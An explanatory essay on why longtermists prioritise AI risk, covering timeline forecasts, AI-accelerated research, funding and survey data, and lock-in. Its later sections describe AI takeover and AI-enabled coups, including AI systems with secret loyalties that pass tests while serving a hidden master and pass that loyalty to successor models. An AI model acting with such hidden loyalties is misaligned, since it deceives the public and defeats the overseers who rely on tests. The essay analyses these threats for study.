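The best-documented case is Neel Nanda, who was studying mathematics and expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. Todd recounts that 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers and helped him find internships. Nanda joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and now leads a team there that studies how AI models work internally. But he was sceptical of longtermism and was persuaded instead by the danger to people alive today. By Todd's account, the introductions and internships also played a large part, so the case is better evidence for the influence of personal advice than for that of a published ranking.

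Todd adds that many of the people his organisation steered towards AI before 2020 now lead teams. He does not say how many would have gone into the field anyway, and people who seek the organisation's advice may already be interested in AI.

80,000 Hours has tried to measure its influence more systematically by tracking "plan changes", its term for users who altered their career plans. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists among the organisation's problems that the number of plan changes due to online content was not growing. This is a mildly discouraging sign for the influence of a published list, though the category covered articles of every kind.

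The field has grown. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working on AI safety in about 2017, and Todd's estimate for alignment and control alone is ten times that. But over the same years AI improved dramatically, donors gave more money, and companies hired their own safety researchers, so the growth does not show how many people entered the field because of the list.

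## Why did the priority grow as AI advanced?

When 80,000 Hours first ranked AI at the top in 2016, the AI system in the news was one that played Go. The estimated size of the future hasn't changed since then, but transformative AI now looks much closer. The expected date matters because longtermist donors can always save their money and spend it later.

If savings grow by 5% a year, a dollar put aside in 2020 becomes $4.32 by 2050, so a donor who expects transformative AI around then should wait unless early work is more than four times as useful as late work. If AI arrives in 2030, the dollar grows to only $1.63, and waiting looks much worse. A near date also makes it more likely that researchers are studying the kind of system that will matter, which had been one of Karnofsky's doubts in 2016. But there is little point in starting some projects, such as training a new generation of academics,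 if AI arrives before they finish.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) when somebody would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. Nobody knew how much that was, so she took reference points, or "anchors", from biology. One is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. At about $10^{15}$ operations per second for about $10^9$ seconds, or 32 years, this comes to

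$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

The highest anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, roughly $10^{41}$ operations. Between it and the lowest are estimates for training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. These estimates depend heavily on how long the network must act before it gets feedback, since each lesson takes more computation when feedback is slow. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

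She then projected how much computation the largest training run could use in each future year, given falling prices and rising budgets, and how much the amount needed would fall as algorithms improved. In her model, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the affordable amount has overtaken the required amount. Her median estimate was about 2050, and she put the probability by 2036 at about 15%, slightly above the 10% Karnofsky had given for the same date.

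The anchors differ by a factor of $10^{17}$, which raises fair doubts about how informative the method is. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but thought the method useful for setting rough limits. That seems right, because the method made it hard to be confident that transformative AI was centuries away but was too imprecise to predict a particular decade.

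In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her dates earlier, putting the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, with a median of about 2040. The largest error in her original model was its estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she had assumed. Over five years, 30% annual improvement makes a given amount of computation 3.7 times as effective, while 200% makes it 243 times as effective. Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

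### An important century, or an ordinary one?

Karnofsky (2021) drew on Cotra's work in *The Most Important Century*, a series of blog posts arguing that this century could matter more than any other in human history. If AI could do everything people now do to advance science and technology, and inventions then came very quickly, a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy might be decades away instead of millennia. Whoever or whatever was in charge during the transition could shape that civilisation for billions of years. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

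Karnofsky wrote the Most Important Century series partly because Open Philanthropy was, as he put it in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, "making really big decisions" based on the belief that this could be the most important century. The series also changes the longtermist argument, because if the far future can arrive within decades, people who want to influence it no longer need to trace the effects of their actions over thousands of years. Some readers were unpersuaded, and *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century* argues that the series' claims are vague and shift from post to post.

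MacAskill, himself a longtermist, had already argued against the idea that we live at the most influential time ever. In a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he found it odd that longtermists so often believed this, since longtermism doesn't imply it. Many of those he knew seemed to think it more than 30% likely. His later paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures a period's influence by how much good a donor can expect to do by spending money directly in it instead of investing.

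His first argument is about base rates. In Greaves and colleagues' case, humanity lasts ten million centuries, so before any evidence, the chance that this century is the most influential is one in ten million. Raising that to 10% would require evidence about a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Arguments about the distant future are rarely that good, and when someone finds them convincing, a mistake in the reasoning is a far more probable explanation.

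MacAskill's second argument is that influence has tended to grow, because people keep learning what is worth doing. An altruist several centuries ago would have done better to save for wiser successors, and the same may be true now. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper points out that one dollar invested at 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years.

The weak point is the starting figure of one in ten million, which treats all centuries alike. Extinction can happen only once, and so can the permanent fixing of a civilisation's values, so decisive moments are more likely to come early than late. It is also much easier to affect everyone while everyone lives on one planet. Karnofsky's series has a calculation that makes the present look unusual without any mention of AI. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be

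$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

times its present size, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at today's rate therefore has at most about 82 centuries left. If the most influential century falls somewhere in that period, the starting probability is about 1 in 82, and quite ordinary evidence could raise it to 10%. That "if" is doing a lot of work, but it is easier to believe than a uniform lottery over ten million centuries.

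A donor choosing between AI and malaria doesn't need to believe that this century is the most influential of all. It could be the thousandth most influential and still be a better time to act than any future period the donor's savings are likely to reach. MacAskill himself has since come to see more need to act soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force people into decisions that would be hard to reverse.

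### Forecasts that were too slow

Progress since then has made the near dates look more plausible than the far ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

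Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI researchers had come somewhat closer, and the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major one by the end of 2027. He had also expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

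Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and has a stake in the answer, but these outcomes are easy to check and he includes the predictions he got wrong. He also reports that AI has had little effect on employment or GDP so far, as most forecasters expected.

It is less clear how far the gains extend beyond tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward models for correct ones. In its November tests, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

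Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's data with records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both measures doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work only about 18 months behind the tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure has been growing more slowly, so the delay may be much longer. The trend on the tests looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the estimated task lengths could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

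### Thorstad against the singularity

Thorstad also doubts that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. His central premise is that ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that steps that cannot be sped up limit the speed of the whole process, and that steady gains in performance have often required exponentially more computing power.

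The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company behind the Claude models. As Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment for themselves.

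In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies. She now works at METR but took no part in the study. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power supplied a third of the old growth and has not sped up, algorithms must now be improving 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. If it supplied half, they must be improving three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Researchers also need computers for experiments, and if labour and computers matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Because ideas are getting harder to find, sustaining the faster pace takes an even larger speed-up in labour, which she puts at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally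 report about twelve.

Her calculation accepts Thorstad's premise. Research returns do diminish, and progress sped up anyway because AI supplied extra labour faster than the problems got harder. Whether that leads to an explosion depends on two numbers. Suppose each doubling of AI capability multiplies research effort by $2^a$, while the next doubling takes $2^b$ times as much effort as the last. With no other source of growth, the time needed for the $n$th doubling is proportional to

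$$2^{(b-a)n}$$

Doublings speed up if $a$ is greater than $b$ and slow down if $a$ is smaller. Thorstad's evidence shows that $b$ is above zero, which does not rule out an explosion.

METR's result isn't enough to predict an explosion either. Anthropic also hires people and buys computers, and growth in these outside inputs can sustain steady progress even when $a$ is smaller than $b$. In this model, help from AI then multiplies the long-run pace by $b/(b-a)$. If $a$ is half of $b$, the pace doubles and stays there. A twofold speed-up would appear both in that case and on the way to an explosion.

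Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, reached a similarly mixed view. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He thinks the results rule out the strongest bottleneck theories, which hold that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computers. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Thorstad's scepticism about an explosion is therefore still defensible in a weaker form, but it is harder to defend as a reason to expect AI progress to stay at its old speed.

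### A nearer date and the size of the risk

Some well-informed people, including the researcher Ege Erdil, expect full automation to take longer than many AI forecasters believe. Even if it came only in 2040, that would match the revised median for transformative AI that Cotra gave in 2022, and it would be a decade earlier than the median she gave in 2020. Anyone who thought AI deserved priority then would have little reason to change their mind because of a 2040 date.

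The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI methods may improve quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will determine when the effects arrive. They want more effort put into making society resilient. The flat employment and GDP figures support their view so far. If they are right, AI is still a large problem, but there is more time to respond and more of the useful work lies outside the AI laboratories.

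Faster progress has changed estimates of how soon the danger from AI might come far more than estimates of how large it is. Karnofsky already gave transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100, so becoming certain of its arrival by then would raise his estimate of this century's risk from AI by half at most, unless he also changed his mind about how likely it is to go wrong. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its work in 2025, it cited the prospect of AGI within a decade.

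Advances in AI could have raised or lowered the chance that it goes wrong once it arrives. A shorter wait leaves less time for safety research, but researchers can now experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

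## How much longtermist money and effort goes to AI?

In 2015, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field's first money to a small group of private donors. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

AI now receives most of the money that longtermists spend on preventing catastrophes, but not most of those donors' total giving. Coefficient also funds malaria prevention, housing reform and farm animal welfare, none of which depends on concern for the far future.

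### AI's share of the money

Coefficient is by far the largest funder, so its totals matter most.

| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| All giving | about $670 million | over $1 billion | over $2 billion expected |
| AI's share of AI and biosecurity together | 85% | 84% | not comparable |
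| AI's share of all giving | about 25% | up to 35% | probably under half |

The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), where the AI total covers technical safety research, security, and recruiting and training people ("fieldbuilding"). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the total for 2025 and describes it as an increase of over 50%, which implies roughly $670 million for 2024. For 2026, Coefficient has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, as much as it forecasts for AI. Because it funds pandemic and animal work too, AI's share should stay below half unless AI grants far exceed $1 billion.

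AI grants more than doubled in 2025, but biosecurity grants doubled too, so AI gained no ground on biosecurity. It did gain on Coefficient's other causes taken together. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* reports a similar pattern from a quick look at Open Philanthropy's older grants, with more money going to AI and about the same amount to other longtermist work as in the previous five years. One reader could not reconcile this with the fact that several well-known organisations had shrunk, including ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster. Both could be right, since money could have moved towards biosecurity and away from other non-AI work while the total stayed steady.

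Shares like these depend on what counts as AI work. For 2024, Coefficient reports $46 million for technical safety research alone and $168 million with security and fieldbuilding included. Longterm Wiki quotes an outside analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2024 that put AI safety at $336 million out of $2.8 billion, or 12%. That analysis probably used a narrower definition than Coefficient's, so the rise from 12% to about a third overstates the change, though AI's share has clearly grown.

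The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much more concentrated. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts its recommended grants, worth about $34 million, by what each organisation had been doing for the past two years:

| SFF, 2025 | Best estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
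| Other catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | under 1% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | 6% |

Some organisations work on several causes, so the author averaged a low and a high figure for each row. Even the low figure for AI is 82% of the total. Nuclear war falls within the third row, whose high figure is under $300,000. The author's impression is that SFF used to give more to nuclear risk and general disaster planning, but the earlier years have not been analysed as closely.

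The Long-Term Future Fund used to be a general alternative for smaller donors, and it gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024. It closed in August 2026, and the new Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

The FTX Future Fund, which depended on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, might have become a rival to Open Philanthropy. It gave away $132 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. That is nearly four times what SFF recommended in 2025, but the fund gave it all within one year, so the total is weak evidence of longtermists' usual spending.

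### Who pays for AI safety?

The fullest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform that itself makes AI safety grants. These are its figures as of 1 November, with the six smallest funders combined:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
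| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| Six others | about $32 million | about $93 million |
| Sum | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

Coefficient's part of the total falls from 72% to 54%, even though its own grants more than double.

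The sums are too high because some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, which then makes its own grants. Some of the thirteen funders also rely on the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, is providing $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and is helping to fund Lightcone Commons.

Manifund got its figure of $409 million for Coefficient by adding up two public lists of grants, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is probably a better measure of its AI work. Totals from public lists can also be far too low, since the 2026 list omits a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

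The $1 billion forecast comes from a May 2026 post by Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI, who now makes AI grants at Coefficient. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* put that year's AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, "in the neighborhood of $1 billion", with more to come from other donors whom Coefficient advises. The forecast was therefore a plan from inside the organization, and a fairly new one, since Coefficient's chief executive had written in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. By September, AI giving was on track to pass $1 billion.

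Much of that money will pay for work in later years, because Coefficient counts grants when it commits to them. Two of the largest are more than $70 million to Redwood Research for two years and $68 million to Epoch AI for three years.

The other two large forecasts are weaker. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated Longview's giving from a running total on its website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million in six months. Doubling the increase gives

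$$2 \times (266-89) = \$354\ \text{million}$$

which assumes that the second half of the year would match the first. By November, Manifund had replaced this with $200 million, a target from Longview's recruitment material that Longview has since taken down.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged far more than it has paid out. It planned to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. According to a September report by Inside Philanthropy, which Manifund cites, it had announced commitments of $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million. These totals include medical research and community grants. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. AI resilience also includes cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people,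 so this money will not all be longtermist in purpose.

This growth weakens one of the original reasons for choosing AI, which was that it was neglected. On 80,000 Hours' old scale, spending of $1.85 billion would cut AI's neglectedness score from 8 to about 3.5. If nothing else changed, AI's overall lead over global health would shrink from 8 points to 3.5, which is almost a close call by 80,000 Hours' standards. Higher estimates of the risk, or better research projects, could restore some of the lead.

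### Wealth from AI companies

According to the July bulletin, the main funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from people newly worried about AI.

That may change now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Its founders and staff can eventually sell their stock and give away the proceeds, and some have long-standing ties to effective altruism. The newsletter Funding Anthropalypse, which appears alongside *Manifund 2025 Regrants*, forecasts that more than $37 billion from people at Anthropic and OpenAI "could be in play next year". Muehlhauser's post mentions dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance over several years.

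No one has granted any of this money. It will reach safety researchers only if the shares keep their value and the owners sell them, donate the proceeds, and choose AI safety over other causes. But even one-twentieth of $37 billion would equal all the funding that Manifund expects in 2026.

Expected wealth is already changing budgets, and the largest visible effect so far is on global health. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. For comparison, GiveWell's grants from all donors totaled $418 million in 2025 (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

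Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says Coefficient expects much more money for global health in future, so it makes sense to spend sooner, while lives are cheaper to save. It warns that this future money may never arrive because it depends on "some extremely volatile assets", which Coefficient does not name. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) takes them to be shares in AI companies, which is a plausible guess.

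Coefficient's second reason comes from its views about AI. If transformative AI arrives soon and goes well, the world may become so rich that it will need less global health charity later. A donor who believes this should buy more mosquito nets now. The forecast is therefore a reason for spending faster on malaria as well as for making AI safety grants, and people who treat the two causes as rivals for a fixed budget can miss this.

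Money from AI companies also creates conflicts of interest, which funders handle in different ways. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in some AI safety and biosecurity businesses, but by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they do not profit from the policies they fund.

### How many people?

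Coefficient divides its staff much as it divides its money. Manifund counts 43 of the 119 people who work on grants at Coefficient (36%) as members of AI teams.

Outside the funders, AI's lead over other causes is probably smaller in effort than in money. Safety researchers need expensive computing power, and AI companies can offer them millions of dollars a year. Coefficient encourages the organisations it supports to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, so each dollar buys less of a person's time than it used to. Todd estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which is a small number for a field expected to receive well over $1 billion.

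Training programmes have grown quickly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. It reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security.

Muehlhauser argues that the field now lacks grantmakers more than money. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually sit unspent for another year. One reader was puzzled by this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that an organisation that could use more money might still fall below Coefficient's standard, or be waiting for someone to review it. He also wanted staff to spend much of their time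 designing new organisations and finding people to run them, which takes far longer than approving an application.

### What effective altruists want

Effective altruists as a group focus less on AI than the funders' catastrophic-risk grants do. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports about 1,850 responses. Respondents rated each cause separately, so they could name more than one top priority.

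| Cause | Called it a top priority |
|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 21% |
| Biosecurity | 15% |
| Mental health | 5% |

About 70% rated AI as a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health.

Global health clearly ranked first in the 2015 survey. In 2019, Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 cause prioritization* found that global poverty ranked first, climate change second and AI third among the 1,687 people who named at least one top priority. Support for AI and animal welfare has risen steadily since the survey first included them. Nuclear security gained support between 2018 and 2020 but has lost it since. Different people answer each time, so the survey cannot show how much of these changes comes from members changing their minds and how much from people joining and leaving.

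Highly engaged members would give 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 30% for less engaged members. People may come to favour AI as they spend more time in the movement, or those who already favour it may be more likely to stay.

Belief in longtermism has not risen along with concern about AI. Respondents were neutral on average about whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, and average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale since 2022. Those who agreed were still more likely to give AI a high priority, so longtermism helps predict who cares about AI. But concern about AI cannot have grown over those two years because more people became longtermists.

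An earlier *EA Survey* asked how members would divide resources between specific causes. They gave AI 23.2% and all other existential risks 16.0%, so AI received 59% of the resources they assigned to existential risks. In 2025, AI received 84% of the money Coefficient gave to AI and biosecurity combined. The funders and the wider community both rank AI first among these risks, but they differ a good deal on how far ahead it should be.

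### Why biosecurity and nuclear risk get less

Toby Ord's risk estimates explain part of the gap. If Coefficient had split its 2025 money for AI and biosecurity among AI, engineered pandemics, and nuclear war in proportion to his estimates, AI would have received about 74%, engineered pandemics about 25%, and nuclear war only about $3 million. Someone who accepts his estimates will not be surprised that nuclear risk gets little longtermist money.

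But a funder has no reason to follow those proportions. Coefficient tries to divide its money so that the last dollar does about as much good in each area. The supply of good projects therefore matters as well as the size of the risk. Biosecurity still seems to have good projects to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) forecast more than $100 million of biosecurity grants for the year, and the total had passed $150 million by September.

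Biosecurity also has more support from outside the movement. Todd puts philanthropic spending on pandemic prevention at about $1 billion a year, several times what Coefficient gives. That used to be a good argument for putting the next dollar into AI. But AI safety funders expect to give more than $1.8 billion in 2026, so the argument no longer holds if one counts only philanthropy.

Nuclear risk is in the weakest position. The MacArthur Foundation's departure cut the field's budget, and longtermists have not filled the gap, though Longview still runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Some of the organisations that might have used the money have also moved to AI. According to the SFF analysis, many groups that once worked on other risks have switched mainly or entirely to AI in the past year or two, so a fund can keep supporting the same organisations and still end up paying for AI work.

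The boundary between AI and biosecurity is also becoming harder to draw. Coefficient's biosecurity team wants to fund tests of whether AI models can help experts make dangerous pathogens, and safeguards to stop the models from doing so. Coefficient counts this work as biosecurity, while the OpenAI Foundation includes protection against biological threats in its AI resilience programme.

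## Why did the concern widen from extinction to lock-in and concentrated power?

AI risk now includes political dangers as well as biological ones. Longtermists first worried mainly that AI would kill everyone or take control for itself. Many now also fear that a few people will use obedient AI to rule permanently, or that societies will gradually hand their decisions to AI until humans have no real say.

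The fears about lock-in and concentrated power follow from the same arithmetic as the fear of extinction. A civilisation that survives for a billion years under a terrible regime may be little better than none. A 10% chance of a permanent regime that halves the value of the future loses as much expected value as a 5% chance of extinction. But no regime in history has lasted anywhere near a billion years, so the comparison matters only if something new could keep one in place.

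### Early warnings

Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least all humans should have a significant share in the benefits of a superintelligence, so that it wouldn't serve only its builders. He thought the exact division might matter less, because the benefits would be so vast that even a tiny share could guarantee a very long and very good life. This reassurance depends on the people in charge being unable to take that share away later.

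In its early investigation, GiveWell mentioned AI as a possible "tool for social control". Karnofsky listed misuse alongside accidents as a risk in 2016. He thought the damage from misuse could be nearly limitless, but did not want such scenarios to dominate people's thinking about AI. He gave less priority to gradual social effects such as unemployment and inequality, because he expected them to be less extreme and somewhat less neglected, and to leave people time to respond. Later researchers took both misuse and gradual change more seriously than he had.

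### How could a regime last for millions of years?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes his warning that the glass may cool and set in a shape that "could be beautiful or deformed". He calls this hardening *lock-in*, meaning that values, institutions or rulers become fixed for a very long time.

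*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains how AI could cause lock-in. Its argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, but does not require superintelligence.

A regime first has to preserve its goals. Written laws and scriptures leave gaps, and nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma that modern technology has created. An AI system could learn in detail what a regime's founders wanted, and later officials could consult it about each new case. Error correction would protect the stored system from accidental changes. In the simplest version, a computer keeps three copies of each piece of data and goes by the majority. If each copy goes wrong independently with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with probability

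$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million, or about one in a hundred million with five copies. A meteor could still destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would also store copies in many places.

The regime would then need servants who stay loyal. It would also have to survive the deaths of its rulers, whose successors may want something else. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, most dictators fall for other reasons, and loyal guards would help them more than long lives. AI could solve both problems, because it does not age and an army of AI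 systems that shared the regime's goals would have no motive to mutiny.

Such systems might still change their values as they learned about the world. The regime could guard against this by restarting an untouched copy of the original system for each difficult decision, or by consulting many copies and following the majority. In the extreme case, it could forbid any philosophy or technology that might raise doubts.

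Finally, the regime must have no serious rivals. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. A regime with no military or economic equal could use AI to watch everyone else and stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a competing power or leaving to settle space. It could spread its data and machines across several planets so no local disaster would end it.

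Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and rivals solid. They are less sure about loyalty, because they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, where it could stop all change. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years if aliens don't interfere.

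All of this requires AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Progress on alignment therefore makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also gives a would-be permanent ruler the obedient AI they need. Alignment is even somewhat easier for a regime without rivals, because it can use slow and expensive methods to check its AI and ban anything more dangerous.

### Why possible does not mean likely

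Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is. They accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could not later change, and that people who thought for long enough might agree about most values anyway.

They do give some reasons to expect lock-in. A ruler would not have to plan for eternity at the start. It would be enough to secure the next few decades, then use that time to secure the next few centuries. Small chances also add up. If each year brings a 0.1% chance that some important feature of society becomes permanent, the chance that this happens within 10,000 years is

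$$1-0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 99.995\%$$

This is a reason to expect some lock-in eventually, but the same assumption implies only about a 10% chance of it in the next century. The calculation provides no evidence about the next few decades, which is what a donor needs when deciding what to fund now.

The Crooked Timber post questions the history behind the molten-glass image. MacAskill claims that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity, and the post describes these claims as contentious. Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series also relied on the idea of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the series and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

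Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, agrees that the future may be very big and matter a great deal, but complains that MacAskill's term "value lock-in" mixes up different things. Values could stop changing because a ruler forbids change, or because long competition has left only the values that spread best. The distinction affects what people should do, since preventing a dictatorship would address only the first cause.

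### A coup without soldiers

Finnveden later worked with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group might gain that much power. It identifies three dangers: AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup now requires, AI systems could have secret loyalties, and a few people could have exclusive access to the best models.

The need for other people's cooperation is an important safeguard against concentrated power today. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile for 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of undertakings that size have to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable, but with enough AI workers they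 could go ahead without doing so.

A leader might openly order engineers to make military AI obey one person instead of the law. An AI with a secret loyalty, by contrast, would pass its tests and appear to serve the public while working for somebody else. If it helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the army or the civil service might later use them. Outsiders would find this especially hard to detect if one company's models were far ahead of everyone else's. AI companies already use some models they have not released.

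Hadshar concedes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups. That record is less reassuring if coups there fail mainly because they require too many people. A few battalions have sometimes seized a country when the rest of the army stood aside.

Taking over one government is still a long way from ruling the world. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describe how a small economic lead might grow into overwhelming dominance. In their toy model, growth itself keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size after $t$ years is $e^{t^2}$. A country one year ahead on the same path is larger by a factor of

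$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}}=e^{2t+1}$$

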